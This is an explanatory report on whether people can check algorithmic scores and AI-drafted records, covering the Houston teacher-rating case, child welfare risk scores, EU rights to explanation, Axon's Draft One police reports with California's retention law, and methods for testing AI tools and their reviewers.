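Public bodies and companies use software to turn a person's records into a single score, such as a rating of a teacher's effectiveness or a child's risk of harm. Unlike the letter the barring service sends to someone it intends to bar, a score contains no statement that the person can dispute as false. Most of this software is older and simpler than the language models that summarize files, but a score given without evidence is also an unsourced answer. The person it describes can't see what it is based on, and often the official who uses it can't either.

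### Teachers who could not check their ratings

In the 2011–12 school year, Houston's public school district began rating teachers partly by their pupils' test results. The ratings came from EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the average improvement of each teacher's pupils on standardized tests with the average across Texas. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, to get an index. A teacher whose index fell below −2 got the lowest of five ratings.

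A small error could change a teacher's rating. If her pupils fell 3.00 points short of the average and the standard error was 1.50, her index was −2.00, which earned the second-lowest rating. One wrong test result that pushed the shortfall to 3.03 points would have lowered her index to −2.02 and her rating to the lowest.

In 2012 the district added low growth scores to its reasons for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Only 20% to 25% of them left in each of three school years, far short of the goal, but a low score still put a teacher's job at risk. In 2014 the local union, the Houston Federation of Teachers, sued on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017).

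Their main argument was about due process. The US Constitution forbids a state to take away someone's property without fair procedures, and for most of these teachers a current contract counted as property. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas relied on a 1970 appeals court rule that a teacher must be told why she is being dismissed in enough detail to show any error. Texas law already gave her a hearing where she could question witnesses and present evidence, but the teachers argued that this was little use against a number that nobody there could check.

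The facts supported the teachers. SAS kept its algorithms and software secret even from the district. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to check them. Each score also depended on the test results of pupils across the state, which the teacher could not see. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher did and still could not reproduce the scores. Even if someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. The district told teachers in its guidance that a correction would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

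The closest precedent involved two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the men could not have them retested. They knew the laboratory's general methods and had cross-examined its director, but the appeals court held that this was not enough because they could not check their own results. Stephen Smith, the judge in the Houston case, thought the same reasoning applied to the teachers. The district had given each of them a general description of the model and a list of the pupils linked to her. A teacher could use the list to spot a pupil she had never taught, but not to find a wrong test result or a software fault.

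The district objected that the Constitution could not force SAS to give up its trade secrets. Smith agreed but held that the secrecy did not excuse the district. If an agency bases dismissals on an algorithm too secret for due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy" and leave the secrets alone. The district also argued that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could disregard. Smith did not believe that an officer could freely disregard the number the district itself used to identify ineffective teachers. He was probably right, though the evidence was indirect. The union identified 12 members who had lost long-term contracts over low scores, and all had resigned, retired or moved to other jobs without termination proceedings.

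Smith refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial, but he did not rule that the district had broken the Constitution. He rejected the teachers' other three claims: that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, that the rules were too vague, and that the district treated teachers unequally. He treated whether SAS had calculated a score correctly and whether the score measured good teaching as separate questions, and the teachers won only on the first. On this reasoning, a district could apparently fire teachers based on a crude measure as long as the teachers could check the calculation.

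The two sides settled in 2017 without a trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers cannot independently test or challenge. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the union's national parent, adds that the district paid $237,000 towards legal costs and agreed to set up a panel on teacher appraisal. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether any teacher's score was wrong, or how much SAS would have had to disclose for the scores to be lawful.

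### Child welfare workers who kept to their own judgment

Officials who use a score may be no more able to check it than the people it describes. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found little sign that workers simply obeyed the scores, although some earlier experiments on automation bias suggest that they might. They transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of child welfare workers decided which of 207 reports of abuse or neglect called for an investigation.

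The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years. A regression model calculated the score from 460 items in past child welfare and benefits records, without using anything from the new report. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance.

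Workers discussed each report and reached a provisional decision before looking at the score. If the score was very high or very low and matched their decision, they said something like "sounds about right" and moved on. They found scores in the middle useless. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and an 8 didn't help a team decide a case it was already unsure about. The screen also showed the removal rate for every score, which could have helped them interpret an 8, but they discussed only the score itself.

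When a score contradicted the child welfare workers' judgment, they usually explained it away. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's history, or to single factors such as alcohol, and left out what they knew about the case. One team closed a report despite a score of 19, saying that the family's earlier problems "are from the past" and that the agency had already investigated them. Another team closed a case of suspected neglect with the same score after a worker pointed out that the boy had food and soap and had eventually got home from school.

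Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, both towards investigating. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a worker to point out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable about closing a report of sexual abuse. Only some of the 207 reports went to teams that could see the score, so the two cases come from a smaller, unstated number of reports.

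The researchers also found no statistical association between scores and decisions, and they took this to confirm that workers held to their own views. The larger trial in the same county used a better test, comparing teams with and without the score. It found suggestive evidence that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

This county's procedure made the teams less likely to defer to the score. People who have already committed to a decision have a reason to defend it. The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, about three times as long as the Los Angeles court attorneys spend on a debt request. In a three-hour training, they learned that the score did not require any particular action. They were also new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them. Workers with less time who saw the score first might behave quite differently.

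Ignoring a score is not always good judgment either. Some of the workers' objections were correct, because the model did leave out the new report, but others were guesses. Several workers assumed that parents' criminal records had raised a score, although the model did not use them. One team suggested that a score was too high because it counted allegations against a father with whom the child no longer stayed overnight. They may have been right, but they couldn't check this from the screen.

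A regression of this kind gives each item a weight, so the developers could have listed and linked to the records that raised a family's score most. The team could then have seen whether the old allegations against the father accounted for the high score. Workers also never questioned a score that matched their own judgment, and a list of records might have shown them that a reassuringly low score meant only that the family had no history with the agency.

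### Field trials of scores in other places

Scores shown without evidence can still improve decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Their decisions about other children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. Part of the fall could be because children in foster care are no longer at home, but the trial is still stronger evidence of benefit than anything in the Colorado transcripts.

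*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes another large field experiment with a score from 1 to 20. It reports that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. A team that dismisses every inconvenient score may be repeating the mistake of leaving such reports uninvestigated.

Elsewhere, rules on using a score have pushed workers to follow it. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research in which workers in a state with tight rules escalated cases that their own judgment would probably not have treated as risky. Some manipulated the assessment instead. Officials therefore don't consistently defer to scores or treat them with healthy scepticism. Much depends on whether they have to justify departing from the score.

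None of this helps workers recognize when a particular score is wrong. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined a child abuse hotline where a software fault had shown workers incorrect scores. It found no evidence that experienced workers were better at compensating for the errors. Experience gives workers a sense of what a score should be, but when they see only a number, they can't trace why it differs.

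### What a European company must explain about a score

European law addresses the problem by giving rights to the person scored. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked how it had reached that result, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. It refused to tell her more, saying that its method was a trade secret.

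The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people subject to a fully automated decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that this means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how those data led to the result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy the law, because most people could not understand it. Telling the person how much the outcome would have changed with different data might be enough.

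An expert in the Austrian case would have required the agency to disclose much more: the formula, the value it gave the customer on each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The agency would also have had to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it disclosed. The Court of Justice did not adopt these requirements as a general minimum.

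The court did, however, point to a separate right that matters more for finding mistakes. The GDPR entitles people to see the personal data an organization holds about them, so that they can check that the data are correct. The court said this right could cover the credit profile the agency had actually sent to the phone company. If that profile differed from what the agency had told the customer, the agency would have to explain how it had reached the real result. By the same reasoning, a person could probably ask to see an AI summary of her own file, unless an exception applied.

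The court held that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied people access when it would expose a business secret. The company does not have to give the secret to the customer, but it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

The Houston ruling did not make SAS reveal its secrets but put the policy at risk, a remedy that would have worked poorly for a private company whose whole business is scoring. The European approach lets scoring continue and has someone independent examine how it works, but an authority needs time and expertise to use the information it receives. In the Austrian case, the local enforcement authority had accepted the agency's explanation as sufficient, although the agency had added nothing since a court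 ordered it to explain more.

The right to an explanation is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as such a decision if a company relies heavily on the score. A decision by an official who has read the file will usually fall outside the rule, even if an AI summary misled her.

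### Explaining a method and showing the evidence

Both courts distinguished a description of how a system works from the material a person needs to check one result. When people ask for that material, developers and agencies often offer the description instead.

| | Explanation of the method | Evidence in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Houston teacher | How the model compares her pupils' progress with the state average | The test results and calculation behind her score |
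| Child welfare worker | The score draws on past child welfare and benefits records | The records that raised this family's score |
| Phone customer | Which kinds of data affect a credit score, and how | Her own data and the profile that the phone company received |
| Woman appealing over her disability benefit | The assistant retrieves pages and writes from them | The employer's letter on page 42 |

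An explanation of the method can reveal a bad method, but not an error in one person's data. If the customer learned that the agency marked down everyone in her postcode, she could object to the rule, but she still wouldn't know if the agency had the wrong postcode for her. Similarly, an asylum applicant who cannot see the summary of his interview can't check it for errors, however well the Home Office describes its tool.

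Some explanations do a little of both. If the agency told the customer that three years at her address would have been enough, and she had lived there for ten, she would know that her data contained a mistake. This works only when the explanation is specific enough to compare with facts she knows, which "We gave certain data equal weight" is not.

How much people need to know about the method depends on the kind of output. The Houston teachers needed both the test results and the formula that turned them into scores, because the results were useless without it. The woman in the benefit appeal needs to know almost nothing about the method. She doesn't have to understand language models to read that the employer offered her only part-time hours. An agency can therefore protect trade secrets and still let people check written findings about a file, since the evidence consists of documents that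 the vendor never owned.

### Article 86 and when it starts

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the affected person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organization that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

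The list includes systems for evaluating workers' performance or ending their contracts, so a model like Houston's would probably be on it if a European school used one. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the 2026 amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, also mentions migration and access to essential services. The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work for a listed decision, so a tool that only summarizes a file may be exempt.

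The start date for Article 86 is not entirely clear. The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally been in force since August.

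But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, and Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems. An organization could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right yet. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also describes the postponed provisions as those that define the legal framework for high-risk systems. The argument seems strong enough that people should not count on Article 86 before December 2027, although a court could disagree.

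The Act applies to a high-risk system that was in use before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make these systems comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that keeps its current software unchanged might therefore go more than three years without having to explain its decisions under Article 86.

The article also doesn't mention showing anyone the evidence. An office could tell the woman in the benefit appeal that an AI had summarized her file and that the officer had refused her partly because she had returned to work in March. She would then know which finding to dispute, but she would still have to work out that it came from a misread letter. A link to page 42 would have shown her that at once.

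### Explanations that make people less likely to appeal

Explanations also change how people feel about losing. In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced the results of a study with 859 British adults, who imagined receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, the press release, gives these averages on scales from 1 to 7:

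| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These changes are sizeable, but the participants had nothing at stake. Someone who owes money or faces eviction after a ruling might appeal no matter what the court explains. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, more than any other aspect of fairness measured. In earlier experiments, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia similarly found that people see AI judges as less fair than human ones, but that the gap shrinks if the AI holds a hearing or gives rulings that are easier to interpret.

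Courts have good reasons to want this. An appeal costs money and causes months of worry, and a hopeless one delays people with better cases. Treating people with respect also has value, whether or not it changes the result. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting people contest a ruling, correcting errors and respecting their dignity. The Houston opinion quotes the US Supreme Court making a similar point, that due process should make people feel fairly treated and also reduce the risk of mistakes.

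An explanation can serve the first aim and work against the second. In the Dublin study, describing how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as explaining the recommendation did (0.93). But a general description doesn't show whether a particular ruling is right, so it would reassure a person with a wrong ruling as much as a person with a right one. The published results don't separate correct from incorrect rulings, so they can't show which of these people the explanations discouraged from appealing.

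Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly. Without explanations, half of each group appeals, so the court receives 500 appeals, 50 of them justified. If a reassuring explanation lowers the rate to 40% in both groups, the court receives 400 appeals. There are 90 fewer unjustified appeals, but ten more people live with a wrong ruling. These rates are invented, because points on a scale do not translate into numbers of appeals.

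Seeing the evidence could affect people who rightly lost their cases differently from those who wrongly lost. A man who sees his signature on the contract may decide that an appeal is pointless, while a woman who reads the employer's letter learns that she has grounds for one. If the appeal rate fell to 35% among people who had rightly lost and rose to 60% among the others, the court would receive only 375 appeals, 60 of them justified. No experiment has shown that people would respond this way, and many might never open the documents. Links could even deter justified appeals by making a wrong ruling look well founded. In Li and Aral's experiment, references made search answers look more trustworthy.

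Evidence from real cases is missing too. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of the effects on anyone whose case had gone through an AI-assisted process in the British justice system. A court that introduces explanations could start measuring their effect with figures it already has on how many people appeal and how many succeed. If the explanations discourage only hopeless appeals, the number of appeals will fall while the number that succeed stays about the same. If successful appeals also fall, and the court's rulings have not become more accurate, the explanations are probably persuading people to accept mistakes.

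## AI-drafted police reports: what an auditor can reconstruct afterwards

An AI-drafted police report becomes one of the documents in a case file, unlike an AI summary of the file, which can be checked against the original documents. Officers in a growing number of American police departments use software to draft reports from their body-camera audio, then edit and sign them. The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, which also sells Tasers and body cameras.

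Many people rely on the report without having seen the incident. Prosecutors use it to decide on charges, judges to decide whether to hold someone before trial, and defence lawyers to look for inconsistencies. Ferguson points out in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that more than 95% of American criminal cases depend on plea bargaining. In most cases, then, no trial tests whether the report is accurate.

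### From a recording to a signed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. The officer stops recording, and the software uploads and transcribes the audio. Five minutes later, the officer can request a draft.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest.
3. The officer can type or dictate further details for the software to work into the draft.
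4. A language model writes the narrative, in the first person by default. It leaves bracketed gaps where the audio lacked necessary information.
5. The officer edits the text, then types their name under a statement that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection" and that they are willing to testify to it.

The software doesn't use the video, so its draft can draw only on what someone said aloud or what the officer added. *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for state legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes an Oklahoma City detective who saw this as a safeguard: "Everything the AI-generated report says was heard." But the audio can include speech that has nothing to do with the incident. In Heber City, Utah, the camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the draft claimed that an officer had turned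 into a frog, according to the technology blog Techdirt. In another error, described in Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025), a report sent to prosecutors in King County, Washington, mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

Agencies can switch on settings meant to make officers read the draft. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim about a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Another requires changes to between 10% and 40% of the words. These settings catch officers who don't read the draft at all, but an officer who skims it would notice an absurd sentence and could still miss a wrong name. The second setting counts moved words as changes, so an officer can satisfy it without correcting anything.

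Axon displays the transcript and recording beside the draft, which helps with checking. However, when an agency creates a new category of user, the default settings let those users read transcripts and generate drafts but not play the recordings. Unless an administrator changes the settings, they can check the draft only against the transcript, which may be wrong.

### The missing drafts

In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published an investigation based on Axon's manuals and records from dozens of police agencies. It found that Axon's Draft One did not save its first draft or any later version. The officer copied the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches"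 for police and prosecutors.

Draft One's logs recorded only that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. EFF found no way to export a list of all the reports written with the tool, and the police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not produce such a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "Draft One". Axon's current guide describes a usage report covering all of an agency's officers, so this problem is now less serious.

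Axon replied that officers remain fully responsible for their reports and must edit, review and approve each one. It told Ars Technica, in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that Draft One mirrors the existing process, in which police save only the final, approved report. Police have long worked that way, but when an officer types a report alone, every sentence comes from the officer, so nobody needs an earlier draft to find out who wrote it.

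### One disputed sentence

EFF gives the example of a report that says "the subject made a threatening gesture". Suppose the recording lasts 45 minutes and the man says he only raised a hand to shield his eyes from a torch. The officer may have seen a threat and added the sentence while editing. Or the AI may have inferred the threat from the officer shouting "Put your hand down!", and the officer may have signed the report without noticing.

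His lawyer needs to know whether he made the gesture and who claimed that he did. She needs the recording to check whether he made it. A link from the sentence to the right moment would let her do that in seconds, but the guide describes no such links. Searching the transcript for "gesture" won't help if nobody said the word, so she may have to play the whole recording.

The lawyer can't tell from the recording who wrote the sentence. This matters most when the footage is too dark to show the man's hand, or the camera was pointing elsewhere. The sentence is a witness's account if the officer wrote it, but if the AI did, it may be a guess that the officer failed to delete, and there may be no witness to the gesture. Without the first draft, the lawyer has to rely on the officer's memory of who wrote it.

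| Record | What it could show about the sentence | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the recording | Whether the footage shows the gesture | Who wrote the sentence |
| AI's first draft | Whether the sentence was there before editing | Whether the AI took it from the officer's notes |
| Officer's notes to the AI | Whether the officer mentioned a gesture | Whether the officer was right |
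| Log of edits | Who added or changed the sentence, and when | Whether the gesture happened |

Linking each sentence to the footage makes the facts faster to check, but it doesn't record who wrote the sentence. A tool could therefore provide either the links or a record of authorship without the other.

### What California requires

California's SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. California's *Penal Code section 13663* contains its main duties:

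- **Disclosure:** agencies must have a policy requiring each AI-assisted report to name the program and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
- **Signature:** the policy must also require the officer to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
- **First draft:** the agency must keep it "for as long as the official report is retained".
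- **Audit trail:** for the same period, the agency must keep a record of "the person who used artificial intelligence to create a report" and "the video and audio footage used", if any.

The law also limits what vendors may do with the data and provides that a draft does not count as the officer's statement. So if the officer in the example deleted a false sentence about a gesture, a lawyer could not present the AI's version as her earlier account.

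A lawyer who has the first draft can compare it with the final report and see whether the disputed sentence was there before editing. If it wasn't, she can't necessarily tell who added it, because a supervisor might also have changed the report. The version of the bill in the committee's July 2025 analysis would have required a record of anyone who made changes. Amendments then narrowed the audit trail, according to the California Legislature's *SB 524*, and the final law doesn't require that record.

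The law also doesn't require links between sentences and footage. Identifying a 45-minute recording is enough to comply, which is like citing "the medical records" in a benefit appeal. The section sets no penalty for a missing draft and doesn't specify when the defence must receive the draft. Ferguson lists access to the audit logs among the questions courts haven't settled.

### How Axon and the police have responded

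When legislators were considering SB 524, Draft One had no setting for keeping drafts. EFF was right that, for agencies to comply, Axon would have to change the product or officers would have to save the drafts themselves. The public defenders who sponsored the bill were wrong to tell legislators that agencies could comply by adjusting the software's settings.

Axon's 2026 guide describes a new feature, planned for release in December 2025, that lets American agencies keep the original draft and download it as a text file. Axon says the feature is off by default so that drafts aren't stored before an agency has updated its policies. California law requires agencies to keep the drafts, so an agency there that leaves the feature off must save them some other way.

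Even with the feature on, some gaps remain:

- The software doesn't store what the officer typed or dictated before the AI wrote the draft. It logs only that the officer added something. If the sentence about the gesture is in the first draft, the lawyer may still be unable to tell whether the AI guessed it or took it from the officer's notes.
- It isn't clear which version the software keeps if the officer asks for a longer or shorter draft before inserting one into the report.
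- An optional setting deletes drafts along with the footage. Axon advises against it for agencies that keep reports longer than recordings, because it would destroy drafts too early.
- If an agency partly seals a case and redacts the narrative, the software deletes the whole original draft unless someone has downloaded it first.

Better records are technically possible. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* outlines a system that compares drafts with finished reports to learn each agency's preferred style. The system deletes both texts within six hours and keeps only general rules about wording and format. A similar comparison could show an auditor which factual claims officers add or remove most often.

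Stanley (2026), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that a company selling both report software and other police equipment has an interest in how reports describe that equipment. An auditor could test this concern by checking whether drafts about Taser use leave out details that are audible in the recordings. The final report alone would not show whether the AI or the officer had left them out.

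There appears to be no public count of how many California agencies have turned on draft retention. Elsewhere, use of these tools is spreading without the same rules. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) found a small but growing number of Michigan departments using AI for reports, while the Wayne County prosecutor urged caution. Prosecutors in King County went further, refusing to accept any narrative written with AI, although they hope the tools will become reliable enough to use.

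Utah was the first state to make police disclose AI use, and the only one until October 2025. From the disclosure, the man's lawyer learns that software helped write the report, so she knows to ask the officer about it, but she can't tell which sentences the software wrote. California's retention rule gives her a document to compare with the final report, which is a much stronger basis for questioning the officer.

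### Objections to keeping more records

The Peace Officers Research Association of California opposed SB 524. It argued that disclosures would make reports look less credible even if an officer had used AI only to correct grammar, and that keeping drafts would add storage, training and labour costs. It also feared that supervisors would mistake record-keeping errors for misconduct.

The objection about credibility has some merit, because the required notice is the same whether AI wrote the whole narrative or tidied up a dictated one. But this is a reason to keep the draft, since an officer could use it to show how little the AI contributed. The law is also narrower than the association feared. It covers systems that write narratives from recordings or dictation, so it should not apply to an ordinary spell-checker.

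Storing the text costs very little. An 800-word draft is about five kilobytes, so 100,000 drafts would take up half a gigabyte, probably less than an hour of body-camera video does. Training staff and answering requests for drafts would cost more. Axon's manager was presumably referring to such requests when he spoke of "disclosure headaches". But sparing prosecutors that work means withholding something that could help the defence.

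A better argument against these rules is that the officer's signature already provides accountability. The officer was there, has promised that the report is accurate and can face questions in court. The officer is also responsible for any false statement in it, no matter who typed it. The footage is also better evidence of what happened than any draft, and a police chief told the US Justice Department's COPS Office that people can check the transcribed words against the video.

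This works well if the officer remembers the incident independently of the draft. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), criminologist Ian Adams and former deputy police chief Christian Quinn argue that writing a report helps an officer remember the event. An officer who only reviews a draft may later recall less, or recall the draft instead of the incident. They cite general research on writing and memory, not an experiment with police, but the concern is reasonable because a trial may take place a year later.

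Quinn's worst case is an officer who testifies, "I don't know, the AI wrote that." Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, described the same fear to reporters, according to Fortune (2024). Without the AI's first draft, nobody can check that answer. Keeping the draft would protect an officer who truthfully blames a software error and expose one who uses the software as an excuse.

### Whether the tools save time

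The main argument for Draft One is that it gives officers more time for other work. Axon's early publicity quoted an officer who said he spent 82% less time on reports, and its website now promises to halve the time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). A sergeant in Heber City estimates he saves six to eight hours a week.

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports the best test of whether Draft One saves time. The researchers randomly assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One or write reports as usual. Across 755 reports, they found no significant difference in the time from opening a report to submitting it. An analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result.

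Before the trial, reports took an average of about 55 minutes. Adams and colleagues designed the trial to detect a saving of ten minutes, so it would very probably have detected the 27 minutes that Axon's current claim implies. It could have missed a saving of a few minutes, particularly because the calculation behind the design treated reports by the same officer as unrelated. The trial took place in 2024, and a newer version of the software might do better.

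Asking officers whether the tool saves time is a poor substitute for timing them. In the podcast, Adams reports that about half of the officers believed it had saved them time. Manchester stopped using it anyway. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, also dropped it after a three-month trial.

There is less evidence on quality. Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) describes a double-blind study in which Draft One's narratives scored better than officers' own on terminology and coherence, and about the same on completeness and neutrality. In a later study, 92 senior officers could not tell which reports AI had helped write but rated those reports as less accurate. Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026) puts the drop at 14 percentile points, from the 50th to the 36th. That result is only just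 statistically significant, and it measures perceived accuracy. Agencies that keep their first drafts could measure actual accuracy by comparing a random sample of them with the footage, much as Home Office specialists checked a sample of asylum summaries.

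## How to test a tool before and after reviewers use it

Before an office relies on an AI tool, it needs to know how often the tool's drafts are wrong and how often the people who sign them notice the errors. Comparing first drafts with the footage would show only how often the drafts are wrong. The office should test the output first, because the mistakes it finds are the ones its reviewers will have to catch.

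### Testing the output alone

The office could begin with 100 closed files that resemble its daily work, including scanned ones. Before seeing the AI's output, two people list the facts in each file that bear on the decision and settle any differences. They make this list first because people who have already read a fluent summary may overlook the facts it omits. They then count how many of the listed facts the output reports, to measure its coverage. Finally, they open every link and judge whether the passage supports the statement, to measure citation precision and recall.

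An output can be mostly accurate but still leave out important information. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), experts reviewed AI-drafted documents meant for drug regulators. They found no critical errors, although some numbers were wrong and some drafts described harmful effects that nobody had reported. The drafts were unsuitable for submission because they lacked information such as doses, group sizes and control group results.

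The checkers will sometimes disagree about whether a passage supports a statement, as the physicians in the SourceCheckup study did, so a gap of two or three points between tools is weak evidence that one is better.

### Running the same file more than once

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one run per file is not enough. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

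Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. If c of the six answers to one question are right, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c right answers. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on ordinary accuracy but only 5/15, or 33%, on this measure. Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for the four variants to get the group's score.

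The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. If their mistakes had fallen at random, the strict score would have been about 60%, so the mistakes must be concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time. The other half came from questions it sometimes got right, and a single run could easily miss those failures.

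Passing one test is also weak evidence that a model will pass the next, even if the two are nearly identical. When a model failed one variant, it was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Among the 12 best models, most groups of variants with any failure had just one troublesome variant.

An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misreading an image, which matters for offices with scanned files. Reading text in images was one of the models' weakest skills. The nine best models had strict scores of 83% to 97% on text-only questions and 64% to 89% on questions with images. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions, also found that models were consistently weak on tasks that people find easy.

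Paying for more reasoning may not help much on some tasks. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, the model's strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical tasks but by only three on visual ones.

These rates don't apply directly to case files. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, and few of their images resemble a faxed medical report. Individual people also answered about 9% of a sample of the final questions wrongly. Some tools, including the one in Los Angeles, also use separate software to turn scans into text before the model reads them, and that software has its own faults.

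An office should therefore repeat the test on its own files. It could run the tool on each file six times, then again after changing details that should not matter, such as the order of the documents, the quality of the scan or the applicant's name. It should record how many material findings change. In the benefit appeal, one run in six might report that the woman can walk 500 metres instead of 50. A reviewer sees only one run and would have no reason to suspect that the others differed. Small error rates also add up over a whole report. If each of ten findings is right in 98% of runs, and the mistakes are independent, the whole report is right in only about 82% of runs.

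### Four groups of reviewers

The next test needs people who do the work, with a realistic time limit and the full file in front of them. The office assigns them at random to four groups. In the benefit appeal, they would see the following:

| Group | What the reviewer has besides the 60-page file |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Answer only | "She went back to part-time work in March" |
| Answer with links | The same sentence, linked to the letter on page 42 |
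| Links only | The question "Has she gone back to work?" and the link to page 42 |

Each comparison between two groups isolates one thing:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Answer only and no AI | The effect of the answer itself, including any overreliance |
| Answer with links and answer only | What links add to an answer |
| Links only and no AI | What finding the passages adds |
| Answer with links and links only | What the answer adds, or spoils, once the reviewer has the evidence |

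The Los Angeles experiment had only the first and third groups. The last comparison might show that an office would do better to buy a search tool and leave the conclusions to its staff.

Both groups that see the answer must see the same wording, and both groups that get links must get the same passages. Otherwise, a better-written answer could cause a difference in results. If a reviewer runs out of time, the software should record the item as unfinished rather than fill in a default.

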